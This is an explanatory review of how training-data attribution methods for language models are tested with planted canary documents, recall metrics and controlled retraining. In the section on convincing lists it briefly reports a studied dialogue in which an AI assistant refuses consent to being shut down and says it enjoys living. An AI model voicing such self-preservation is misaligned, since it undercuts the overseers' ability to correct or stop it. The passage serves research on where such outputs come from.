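# Testing training-data attribution with planted documents and controlled retraining

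## What does training-data attribution claim, and why does it need testing?

Training-data attribution scores the documents in a language model's training data by how much each one contributed to a given output or behaviour. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes uses that include choosing better training data, finding the texts behind toxic or biased replies, tracing a stated fact to its source and putting a price on data. Most of these uses depend on the causal claim that the model would have behaved differently without the document. Developers can rarely check this claim, because they would have to retrain the model without the document.

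### From documents to scores

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During training, a program runs the model on documents and compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6 and a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.2. The program then computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Every document changes the parameters in this way, but the changes accumulate in the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which document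 caused which change.

Suppose a model is trained on a corpus of one billion tokens that includes documents about 40 fictional towns, one of which is called Tolbeck. Each town has 50 documents of about 300 tokens (guidebook entries, letters, council minutes), and every document states that the town hall is built of granite. The 2,000 documents total about 600,000 tokens, or 0.06% of the corpus. Nobody has trained this model, and any results given for it are made up.

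A query is the output or behaviour that an attribution method has to explain, such as the answer "granite" to the prompt "The town hall of Tolbeck is built of". The method takes in the training documents, one or more queries and the model's parameters, and returns one number for each training document. Sorting the numbers gives a ranking. A human reader usually looks at the top ten or so documents, but the ranking has a top ten even if none of them influenced the output or behaviour.

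### The influence-function score

The best-known score comes from influence functions, a tool of robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning. For a document d and a query q it is

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

The last factor, ∇L(d), is the gradient of the loss on the document. It describes how changes to the parameters would make the model predict the document better or worse. The first factor, ∇L(q), is the gradient of the loss on the query. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that improves the model on the document also improves it on the query.

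The influence formula places the inverse of the Hessian H between the query's gradient and the document's gradient. H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the loss curves sharply, many other documents hold the parameters in place and one document can shift them very little. Where it curves gently, the same push moves them further. In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the curvature is 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Document A has gradient (2, 0) and document B has (0, 1). The dot product with the query gradient is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.5 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks first.

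The formula's derivation assumes that training has reached the parameters that minimise the average loss over N documents. Giving document d a small extra weight ε shifts this minimum by about −εH⁻¹∇L(d), and multiplying the shift by the query gradient gives the approximate change in the query loss. Adding one copy of d corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing it corresponds to ε = −1/N.

The sign convention differs between papers. In the form above, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses, a positive score means that the document lowers the query loss and so makes the output more likely. Removing it should raise the query loss by about score/N. Koh and Liang define influence as the change in loss when the document gains weight, which puts a minus sign in front and gives a helpful document a negative score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions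 and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign again, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower confidence in the prediction.

Nobody can compute the inverse Hessian exactly for a large model, because the matrix has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the method to models of 52 billion parameters by treating the layers as independent, including only the parameters of one type of layer, and adding a small constant to the curvature so that the inverse exists. They acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that the derivation assumes training arrived at a single best set of parameters, whereas real training stops early, at one of many possible places. The formula therefore approximates the result of nudging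 the finished model towards a document while penalising any drift in its parameters and in its outputs on the training data. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against that quantity but left open how well it matches the effect of real training.

### Families of methods

Gradient-similarity methods drop the Hessian and compare the two gradients directly, by their product or by the angle between them. Influence functions keep an approximate Hessian, and methods such as EK-FAC (which Grosse and colleagues used), TRAK and TrackStar differ largely in how they approximate it. Other methods follow the training trajectory. TracIn, for instance, adds up gradient products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so its scores can include a document's early effects.

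A fourth family of methods retrains the model. To build datamodels, the standard example, researchers train many models on different subsets of the data and fit a simple rule that predicts a model's output from the list of documents in its subset. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) counts such methods among the most successful but rules them out for pretraining, the long first run over a broad corpus, because even one such run is expensive.

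Retrieval baselines rank documents by similarity of text or representation and do not estimate influence. BM25, a formula from search engines, counts the words that a document shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Other baselines compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning, or the internal states of the model under study. Jiao and colleagues call BM25 and the comparison of internal states "non-attribution baselines", but not everyone makes this distinction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the name "training data attribution" for a component that retrieves the training passages most similar to an output, and states that this does not estimate the causal effect of removing them.

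### Three claims in one

When someone reports that a document is "behind" an output, this can mean that the document resembles the output, that it contains the information that supports the output, or that its presence in the training data changed the model.

A Tolbeck bus timetable with a stop called "Town Hall" resembles the granite query but doesn't support the answer, whereas any of the 50 Tolbeck documents does. Finding out whether one of those documents changed the model requires comparing two training runs, because reading the documents can't show their effect on the model.

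Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish the second claim from the third. A source is corroborative if it contains the output word for word, paraphrases it, or implies it. This doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model. A source is contributive if a model trained without it would behave differently, which can mean a change in the loss on the answer or a change in the answer's meaning. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed to the meaning if removing it from training would change the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the model would then give the same length in metres, although the loss may well have changed.

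A document can support an answer without having affected it, and the reverse is also possible. A Tolbeck document can state the answer and have changed nothing, because the other 49 had already taught it. A document about one of the other 39 towns doesn't mention Tolbeck, but it may have helped teach the model that town halls in texts of this kind are granite. A text stating that Tolbeck's hall is brick closely resembles the query but pushes the model away from answering granite.

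Chang and colleagues measured the gap between supporting a fact and influencing a model's prediction of it, using a real corpus. They trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages, about 160 billion tokens, and used 5,415 facts as queries. BM25 ranked a passage that supports the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, while TrackStar, their gradient-based method, did so for 51.5%. Then they took retrieved passages one at a time, trained the finished model on each for one more step, and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average and BM25's by 0.83%. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences marked in the dataset as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

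This is good evidence that a passage's support for a fact differs from its influence on a model, but weaker evidence that TrackStar finds the true causes of a model's output. The extra training step measures how one more exposure to a passage changes a finished model, which may differ from the passage's effect during training. The test also somewhat favors TrackStar, because TrackStar's scores are built from gradients and the test is a single gradient step. Chang and colleagues chose this test because removing passages and retraining was infeasible at that scale.

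Resemblance is still a reasonable first guess at which training documents mattered. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, call it a near truism that models make predictions similar to their training data. They separate this "similarity hypothesis" from the "data attribution hypothesis" that a behaviour traces back to a specific set of examples, which carries the often unstated assumption that the set is small compared with the corpus. Their measurements suggest some caution about the similarity hypothesis as well. Test texts with more close neighbours in a pretraining corpus were easier for the model to predict, but only slightly, and the relation reversed when they estimated how densely the corpus surrounded each text from a random sample instead of the nearest neighbours.

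### One document or many

The leave-one-out effect of a document is the query loss of a model trained without it minus the query loss of a model trained with it, all else being equal. The effect is positive when the document helped, and score/N should approximate it. Koh and Liang checked this on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, removed them one at a time, and retrained after each removal. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Jiao and colleagues call such checks prohibitively expensive for large language models. Even approximate versions that need less compute take hundreds of training runs.

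For many purposes, the leave-one-out effect would be the wrong quantity even if measuring it took no compute. Suppose the invented model gives "granite" a probability of 0.900 for Tolbeck. Removing one of the 50 documents lowers it to 0.898, because the other 49 contain the same information. Fifty such effects add up to 0.10, but removing all 50 documents at once lowers the probability to 0.40, a drop five times as large. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) also point to the possibility that removing any single point from a cluster of training points hardly matters, while removing all of them does.

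A group effect is the average change in a behaviour when a group of documents is present rather than replaced by its matched control, meaning texts of the same length, topic and format without the tested content. The average is taken over several seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices. The size of the effect depends a good deal on which documents are in the group. At 0.40, the model still favours granite for Tolbeck because granite is a common building stone and the 1,950 documents about the other towns are still there. Replacing all 2,000 would instead measure the effect of the whole set, which is presumably larger.

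A shortcut is to add up the influence-function scores of the group's members. This sum relies on an approximation meant for tiny changes, and Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the approximation can be inaccurate when a whole group is removed.

### Why a convincing list proves little

The most striking results in training-data attribution are lists of documents. Grosse and colleagues took a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses consent to being shut down and says that it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the dialogue but were otherwise about bishops and coalition politics. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely as his crew prepares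 to leave, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Nobody retrained the larger model without these passages, however revealing they seem. The scores were also computed for the pretrained model, whereas the assistant that produced the dialogue had been trained further.

One problem is that readers judge such a list by its content, which is what the first two claims are about. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same Tolbeck documents for a model that hadn't been trained on any of them, and the list would still look excellent. The search procedure can also favor passages that resemble the query. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the corpus, and for some searches they filtered the candidates by words shared with the query before computing any gradients, so those passages already resembled it.

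The way scores are computed also gives a reason to doubt the order of the ranking. Most scores use gradients from the end of training. Yu and colleagues show that the usual loss scales each token's gradient by one minus the token's probability, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the model has learned about Tolbeck's granite so well that it predicts the word "granite" with probability 0.99, that factor is 0.01, and the word that taught the model the fact adds almost nothing to its document's score.

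An odd-looking list doesn't prove that the attribution failed, either. TrackStar's top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was a notice for a comedy podcast, which Chang and colleagues put down to noise. The model also correctly gave Addis Ababa as Alemayehu Shumye's place of death, and TrackStar's top passage for that answer was the biography of a professor with the same first name. That may be noise too, or the model may have guessed the place from the name, and reading the passage can't show which explanation is right.

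Two broader studies give empirical support to this doubt. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly across several tasks, and suggests that earlier successes owed more to the choice of case studies than to accurate computation, though it covers a limited range of models and tasks. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information (gradients, internal states, embeddings or shared words) agreed moderately in their rankings. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied with the task. Methods that disagree this much cannot all be estimating the same causal quantity well, and even close agreement would not have shown that their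 estimates were accurate.

A test therefore needs a correct answer known independently of the method. The experimenter can plant canary documents, whose content and position in the training data are known, and count how many the method ranks at the top. In the Tolbeck example, this shows whether the method finds the 50 documents that could have taught the model the fact. To test whether they did teach it, the experimenter can use counterfactual retraining, which means replacing those 50 with matched controls, training again, and checking whether the model still answers "granite".

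## How are canary documents designed and planted?

Planting known text in training data began as a privacy test. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) inserted invented sequences, or canaries, into training data and measured how far the model had memorised them. Researchers can plant documents the same way to test training-data attribution, but the model also has to learn something from them that it couldn't have learned elsewhere, and they have to look enough like ordinary documents that finding them is a fair test. Most evidence on canary design still comes from privacy research, so it measures what models memorise, not how well attribution methods trace it to training documents.

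### Strings, facts and behaviours

The simplest canary is a random string, such as a four-digit code next to an invented person's name. Before training, all 10,000 codes are equally likely. After training, the experimenter computes the model's loss on every code and sees where the planted one ranks. Privacy researchers report the rank as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

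If a model was not trained on the code, the code could rank anywhere, so its median exposure would be about 1. An exposure of 4 means the code ranks 625th, and the maximum of 13.29 means it ranks first.

Testing whether a model trained on a randomly drawn canary doesn't require a second training run. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) considers a string drawn uniformly at random from a set, independently of the model and the rest of its training data. If the model never trained on the string, the chance that it ranks in the top k among the strings in the set is at most k divided by the size of the set. For a four-digit code in the top ten, that is 0.1%. An ordinary sentence can't provide this guarantee, because its alternatives were not equally likely to begin with.

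However, random strings test little beyond verbatim memory, because nobody can paraphrase a code and the model can't apply it to anything. They also make an easy attribution test, since BM25 or any other word-matching formula will find the only document that contains the string.

An invented fact can be stated in many different sentences and can answer many different questions. For *HUBBLE*, a family of open models for studying memorisation, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted biographies of fictional people. One is Dora Sloan, an American competitive diver born in Phoenix in 1968. Wei and colleagues drew nationalities and occupations from a database of real people, chose names, birthplaces and universities to fit the nationality, and made up birth dates, email addresses and long random identifiers. Each biography therefore contains both invented facts and a random string. The biographies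 read much like natural text, although they all follow the same template.

Invented facts are imperfect canaries because a model can guess some of them. Hubble models that had not been trained on the biographies still gave the right nationality from the name alone more often than chance. An experimenter can avoid such guesses by planting a fact that contradicts common knowledge, such as the sun rising in the west, but the canary then conflicts with what the model has already learned. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared false facts of this kind with rare words and random hexadecimal strings, and found the hexadecimal strings consistently easy to detect with most models. It planted the canaries in prompts, though, so the comparison doesn't show which kind a model learns best from training.

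A canary can also demonstrate a behavior. An experimenter might plant 50 dialogues in which an assistant gives every distance in leagues, then ask the model about distances that appear in none of them. To pass, the model has to give these new distances in leagues too, so remembering the dialogues isn't enough.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, show how easily an experimenter can teach a behaviour when they meant to teach a fact. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to turn rough emails into formal ones. The formal version of each canary email ended with a four-digit code, and it was the same whether the rough draft included the code or had it blanked out. When the draft included the code, the model learned to copy. Given a draft with a new code, it always wrote the new one and showed no sign of remembering the old one.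 When the code was blanked out, the model could predict it only by memorising it, and it did.

Teaching a model a general behaviour can also be difficult even with many planted examples. Wei and colleagues planted questions and answers from several standard tests. The models memorised many of them, but on unseen questions from the same tests they mostly did no better than models without the planted material. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, they did worse. Natural text also contains many examples of most behaviours, and searching for matching strings will not remove them from the corpus.

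### Why plant paraphrases?

If the experimenter in the Tolbeck example had planted one guidebook entry 50 times instead of 50 different documents, the influence-function formula would have given every copy the same score, because identical texts have identical gradients at any one set of parameters. The ranking would have put either all 50 copies at the top or none, so they would effectively have provided only one test. Developers also tend to remove exact duplicates from a corpus before training, so real facts rarely reach a model as 50 copies of one page.

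Planting a group of paraphrases lets the experimenter check whether recovery depends on shared wording, because some paraphrases share many words with the query and others share few.

Paraphrasing also changes what the model learns. Wei and colleagues trained two extra models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, replacing each copy of a biography with a different paraphrase. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and a string-matching program rejected any that left out one of the person's details. The researchers then hid one detail of a biography and asked the models to pick it from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies was right 100% of the time, compared with 89% for the one trained on paraphrases. But when the prompt contained only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better at high doses, apparently because it had linked the facts more to the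 person than to the original wording.

Paraphrases didn't always work. The smaller model trained on them could not state the facts in text it generated, and neither model could answer multiple-choice exam questions after training on rewordings of them. An experimenter who switches from copies to paraphrases will probably need a higher dose or a larger model.

The training data also needs to include either all members of a group or none. Wei and colleagues learned this from ELLie, a set of puzzles about sentences with missing words, in which many items share a first sentence. They had assigned the number of copies item by item, so an item with no copies could be closely related to one with 16. Models trained with the planted text scored above 50% on items they had never seen, while models trained without it scored close to zero. They concluded that ELLie was useless for studying the effect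 of the number of copies.

### Planting documents step by step

Hubble has the most fully documented procedure for planting text in a pretraining corpus. The planted material includes book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, court records, chat logs and test questions. The corpus is about 500 billion tokens of filtered web pages.

The first step is to remove natural matches, because if a planted text already occurs in the corpus, the total number of copies is unknown. For planted texts longer than 10 tokens, Wei and colleagues searched the corpus and deleted the documents that matched. A match had to cover the whole text, or at least half its length if the text was longer than 40 tokens. This removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. Test questions are usually very short, so deleting every match could have removed too many documents, and they dropped the matching questions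 instead. Neither search finds documents that state the same content in other words, which could matter for a passage from a famous book but hardly matters for a text about a fictional diver.

They then assigned each text at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. In the smaller sets, they used only 0, 1, 16 or 256. The texts with zero copies come from the same source as the others and differ only by chance, so they serve as a comparison group. They gave far fewer texts a high number of copies. For each text with 256 copies, there were roughly 28 with none, 10 with one and 10 with four.

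The third step is to insert the copies into the training data. The training program reads sequences of 2,048 tokens, each containing several documents separated by markers. For each copy, Wei and colleagues picked a random sequence and inserted the copy between two of its documents, with markers on both sides. They then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the planted text. The rest of the training data stays almost the same and in the same order. Planted documents still differ slightly from natural ones because the end of a sequence can split a natural document but never a planted one.

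The planted copies totaled 79.9 million tokens. That is 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of a 500-billion-token one, well below the 3% at which earlier work had found that repeated data harms a model. Wei and colleagues trained eight core models, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), corpus size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and data type (standard data without the planted text or perturbed data with it). The perturbed models showed no loss of ability on general tests.

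### Dose, spacing and timing

Each planted document must appear enough times for the model to learn its content, but researchers can't know the right number of copies in advance. Wei and colleagues chose their range after trial runs with small models. They later measured how well the loss separates planted biographies from unplanted ones. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen planted biography has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unplanted one, so 0.5 means no difference. All three models trained on 500 billion tokens.

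| Copies | 8 billion parameters, perturbed | 1 billion parameters, perturbed | 8 billion parameters, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.557 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.516 |

A single copy left almost no trace, but sixteen copies left a clear trace in the larger model and a much weaker one in the smaller model.

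The number of copies a model needs also rises with the amount of other text in the training data. On nearly all tasks, memorisation grew more slowly with the number of copies in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. A text with 16 copies appears about once every 3,000 training steps in the shorter run and once every 15,000 in the longer one. Because the planted text's share and spacing changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Wei and colleagues recommend dilution to protect sensitive data, but someone planting canaries would want to counteract it with more copies.

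The spacing between repetitions of a canary itself affects memorization, at least in fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a model that reads screenshots, showing it each canary twice, 16, 63 or 125 training steps apart. Exposure was higher with a gap of 125 steps than with 16, wherever in training the second showing fell. They suggest that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain part of the difference. The rate fell during these runs, and a wider gap puts the first showing earlier, when the rate was higher.

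To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Two received the planted text only in the first or the second half of training, and the other four only in a single quarter. The model that received all of it in the first quarter had not retained it by the end of training, while the model that received all of it in the last quarter retained more than the one that received the same text throughout. Checkpoints showed that memorization rose while copies were still appearing in the training data and decayed once they stopped.

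Late planting doesn't always help, however. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showing it each canary eight times. At a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 for canaries shown in the first fifth of training, 8.74 for the middle fifth and 13.29 for the last. When the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, late canaries had the lowest median exposure, at 1.32, compared with 8.76 for the first fifth and 8.16 for the middle. The Hubble models also had a falling learning rate, but it never dropped below a tenth of its peak, and their training runs were far longer, which left more time for them to forget early text. These differences probably explain the opposite results, although no experiment has tested this directly.

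The other canaries in the training data can also affect whether a canary is detectable, so a dose that worked in one mixture may not work in another. In the email experiment, canaries shown twice were detectable when the training data also included canaries shown up to 64 times. When all the canaries were shown twice, exposure fell to the level of guessing. For GPT-OSS-20B, canaries shown four times had a median exposure of 3.36 on their own and 13.29, the maximum, alongside canaries shown more often. Wei and colleagues found very little interference when they compared their full mixture with models trained on only the copyright, the privacy or the test material. The two findings may be compatible. Schwarzschild and colleagues' canaries all shared one format, so heavily repeated ones could have taught the model that format and made the rare ones easier to learn, whereas the Hubble comparison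 was between quite different kinds of text.

Spreading the copies at random over the whole training run seems the most sensible default for testing attribution, because natural documents on a topic are usually scattered too. Planting them all near the end could make methods that use gradients from the finished model look more accurate than they are.

### Did the model learn it, and only from the canaries?

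If an attribution method ranks none of the 50 Tolbeck documents near the top, the experimenter needs to rule out two possibilities before counting the result against the method. The model may have already assigned a high probability to granite before training, or it may never have learned the fact at all. In either case, the documents didn't cause the answer, so the low ranking is correct.

The first check is that the model did not already know the content. In pretraining there is no earlier model to test, so Hubble tests its standard models instead. The last column of the table shows no difference in these models between biographies that were planted in other models' training data and those that were not. MUNCH, a test of metaphors, failed this check because the standard models already answered over 96% of it correctly, which left little room for planted copies to raise the score. Granite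 is a poor choice for the same reason, since the invented model gives it a probability of 0.40 even without the Tolbeck documents. A less likely material for the town hall, such as whalebone, would have a starting probability much closer to zero.

In fine-tuning, the experimenter can question the same model before and after. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, score each canary c by

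s(c) = log P(c | model after training) − log P(c | model before training)

The subtraction corrects for text that was easy to predict all along, but training on emails also makes every email more likely, including those the model never saw. To correct for this too, Mitchell and colleagues produced 6,000 canaries of each kind, planted a random 3,000 and kept the rest as a control. If the planted canaries gained 30 on average and the others 18, only the difference of 12 would be due to planting. Unseen text also became more likely in Hubble, where the perturbed models assigned higher probabilities than the standard models even to biographies with zero copies, because they had learned the template from the other biographies.

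The second check is that the model shows the content after training, and the result depends on how the experimenter tests for it. For the larger Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages showed an effect at 4 copies, but verbatim continuation showed one only at 16. The models could complete a person's random identifier when given the whole preceding biography, but not when given only the name. A model can also learn one fact from a document but not another, so the check has to cover the fact the query is about.

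A check of whether the model has learned a canary can be worthless if the query contains the answer, because the model can simply copy it. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' messages, with a reference code visible in each canary message. After 64 showings, the model copied every code correctly. When they hid the code during testing, median exposure was below 1.2, about what guessing would give. Models trained with the code hidden reached maximum exposure by 16 showings. A similar problem might arise in an ordinary document that states a fact twice, since the model can predict the second mention by copying the first. It is safest to run the check with the exact query that will be used to test the attribution method.

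A model may contain the content even when tests fail to draw it out, so Wei and colleagues treat their own tests as lower bounds. This matters less for attribution, which requires a visible output or behaviour to explain.

### Unusual or natural?

A canary that resembles nothing else in the corpus is easier to tell apart afterwards, while one that resembles ordinary documents says more about how a method would do on them. Up to a point, unusual text also leaves a stronger trace in the model. Mitchell and colleagues looked for that point by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on emails from the energy company Enron. They compared six kinds of canary:

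- tokens drawn at random
- real emails that they had held back
- real openings with endings written by a model
- one rare pair of tokens repeated 30 times
- a template filled in with invented personal details
- emails written by the model itself at temperatures from 0.8 to 3

Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At 0.8 the emails read almost normally, and at 3 they look like gibberish.

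The best canary depended on the test. High-temperature emails left the strongest signal when the task was to tell planted canaries from unplanted ones, and random tokens did poorly below 30 copies. When the model had to complete the last 10 tokens of a canary from the first 50, emails at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 did better than every other kind. A model seems to learn surprising text best when it keeps some of the structure of language. The level of surprise that was memorized best also rose with the number of trainable parameters. Mitchell and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in their main experiment, so the best temperature for full pretraining could well be different.

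Another drawback of strange text, according to *The Canary's Echo* (2025), is that a model may memorise it but almost never produce it in normal use. Attribution queries are often text the model wrote, and a canary that never appears in that text gives the method nothing to explain. The paper proposes canaries with a natural opening and a surprising ending, so that ordinary prompts can lead the model to produce them.

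Odd canaries raise a more serious worry for attribution. Text that the model predicts badly tends to have large gradients, and a method that multiplies gradients may rank it highly for almost any query. Such a method could recover every canary without tracing any output to its training data. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes a check that would help, though it concerns DNA sequences and was meant to test whether someone could filter out the canaries before training. The check computes simple properties of every sequence, such as how evenly it uses the four DNA letters, and measures how well each property alone separates planted sequences from real ones. For the Tolbeck documents, the properties could be length, word rarity and the loss under a model that has never seen them. If any of these picks out the 50 documents, high recovery may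 only mean that the method finds odd text well.

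## How well do attribution methods recover planted documents?

Most standard attribution methods have done poorly at finding planted documents, often worse than BM25. Recent changes to how they compute scores have helped a great deal, at least in fine-tuned models.

### Measuring recovery

Recall@k is the share of the true documents that appear among the k highest-ranked ones. Suppose a method ranks the 2,000 documents about the 40 invented towns for the Tolbeck query, which has 50 true documents. If 20 of those 50 are in the top 50, Recall@50 is 0.4. In a random ranking, each true document has a 50 in 2,000 chance of landing in the top 50, so the expected Recall@50 is 0.025.

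Precision@k is the share of the top k results that are true documents. It can differ widely from Recall@k. The top ten can include at most a fifth of the Tolbeck documents, so a perfect ranking has a Precision@10 of 1 but a Recall@10 of 0.2. Recall@N avoids this limit by setting k to N, the number of true documents, so a perfect ranking always scores 1.

Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first true document, so it ignores all the other true documents. A method that ranked one Tolbeck document first and the other 49 last would get a perfect 1, but its Recall@50 would be 0.02. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) favors recall because many claims need several pieces of evidence.

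The area under the precision-recall curve needs no cutoff. It is usually estimated by averaging the precision at each rank where a true document appears. If the Tolbeck documents filled places 51 to 100, Recall@50 would be 0 and this area would be 0.31. A measure with a similar name, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true document ranks above a randomly chosen document from the rest. The same ranking would have an AUC of 0.97, even though its top 50 contains no true documents.

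### FTRACE, the first benchmark for facts

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built FTRACE, the first quantitative test of this kind, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They took Wikipedia sentences from TREx, a dataset that lists the facts each sentence states. They then hid the subject or object of a fact and fine-tuned the model mT5 to fill the gap. The queries stated the same facts in template sentences. To find facts the model had learned from fine-tuning, they kept only queries whose answer was not among the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterwards.

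For each query, the methods ranked only a subset of the 1.56 million training examples, because scoring all of them would have taken too much compute. The subset contained all the true examples, BM25's top 100, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random ones. This made the task easier than a full search, because it removed most of the wrong examples that could have ranked first.

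BM25 still performed best, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78. TracIn reached 0.49 on the fine-tuned model, and the best combination of gradients and internal states reached 0.68. Jiao and colleagues later tried an adapted version on a newer 1-billion-parameter model, where BM25 had a Recall@50 of 0.78 and the best gradient method had 0.23.

On a second dataset, with invented facts, the order reversed and TracIn beat BM25. Akyürek and colleagues gave each made-up entity a number and four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a query often used different words from the documents that answered it. TracIn's mean reciprocal rank was 1.00 and BM25's was 0.88. Of each method's top ten documents, 99.5% of TracIn's answered the query, compared with 52% of BM25's.

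The invented facts removed two of BM25's advantages. They reduced the overlap in wording, and the model couldn't have known them before fine-tuning. The model had been pretrained on all of Wikipedia, so it may already have nearly known many of the real facts. Gradients during fine-tuning are small for such facts, which gives a gradient method little signal, a problem Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. Because the invented facts removed both advantages at once, the comparison can't show how much each one mattered.

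### CATT: changing one property at a time

Yu and colleagues designed the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), released in October 2026, to separate such causes. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on many versions of two invented tasks. They varied the number of documents per fact, the number of facts, and whether the data included look-alike documents, which they call distractors. They trained three models on each version, each with a different data order.

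In the first task, the model learns functions that each return the same answer for every input. The function names and answers are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary, so the model can't have seen them in pretraining. Another language model wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, test code and cheat sheets. A document about the function f7 might show that it returns the token v7 for both −91 and 648. The queries, such as "The output of f7(42) is", use inputs and phrasing that don't appear in any of these documents. For each document, the version with distractors adds one line that copies the query's phrasing and ends in the same answer, but names a different function.

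The second task teaches rules for sending objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. A suitcase, for example, goes to Birch if it has a red strap, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document states the rule and lists eight examples. The queries use a new noun, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties. This task has no distractors.

The models reached 100% accuracy on the functions with five or more documents per fact when there were no distractors. The routing rules were harder to learn, with accuracy of 69% at three documents per rule, where guessing would give about 50%, and 96% at 50 documents. Recall is averaged over all the queries, so some misses with fewer documents per rule may come from rules that the model hadn't learned.

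The table shows Recall@N for the function task with 50 facts. A random ranking would get 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them.

| Method | Distractors | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | no | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | no | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | no | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
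| TRAK | yes | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | yes | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| TrackStar | yes | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| BM25 | yes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

TRAK found most of the true documents when each fact had only one, but almost none when each fact had 50. EK-FAC's performance dropped less. On the routing rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32 at any dose, while BM25 scored 1.00 throughout.

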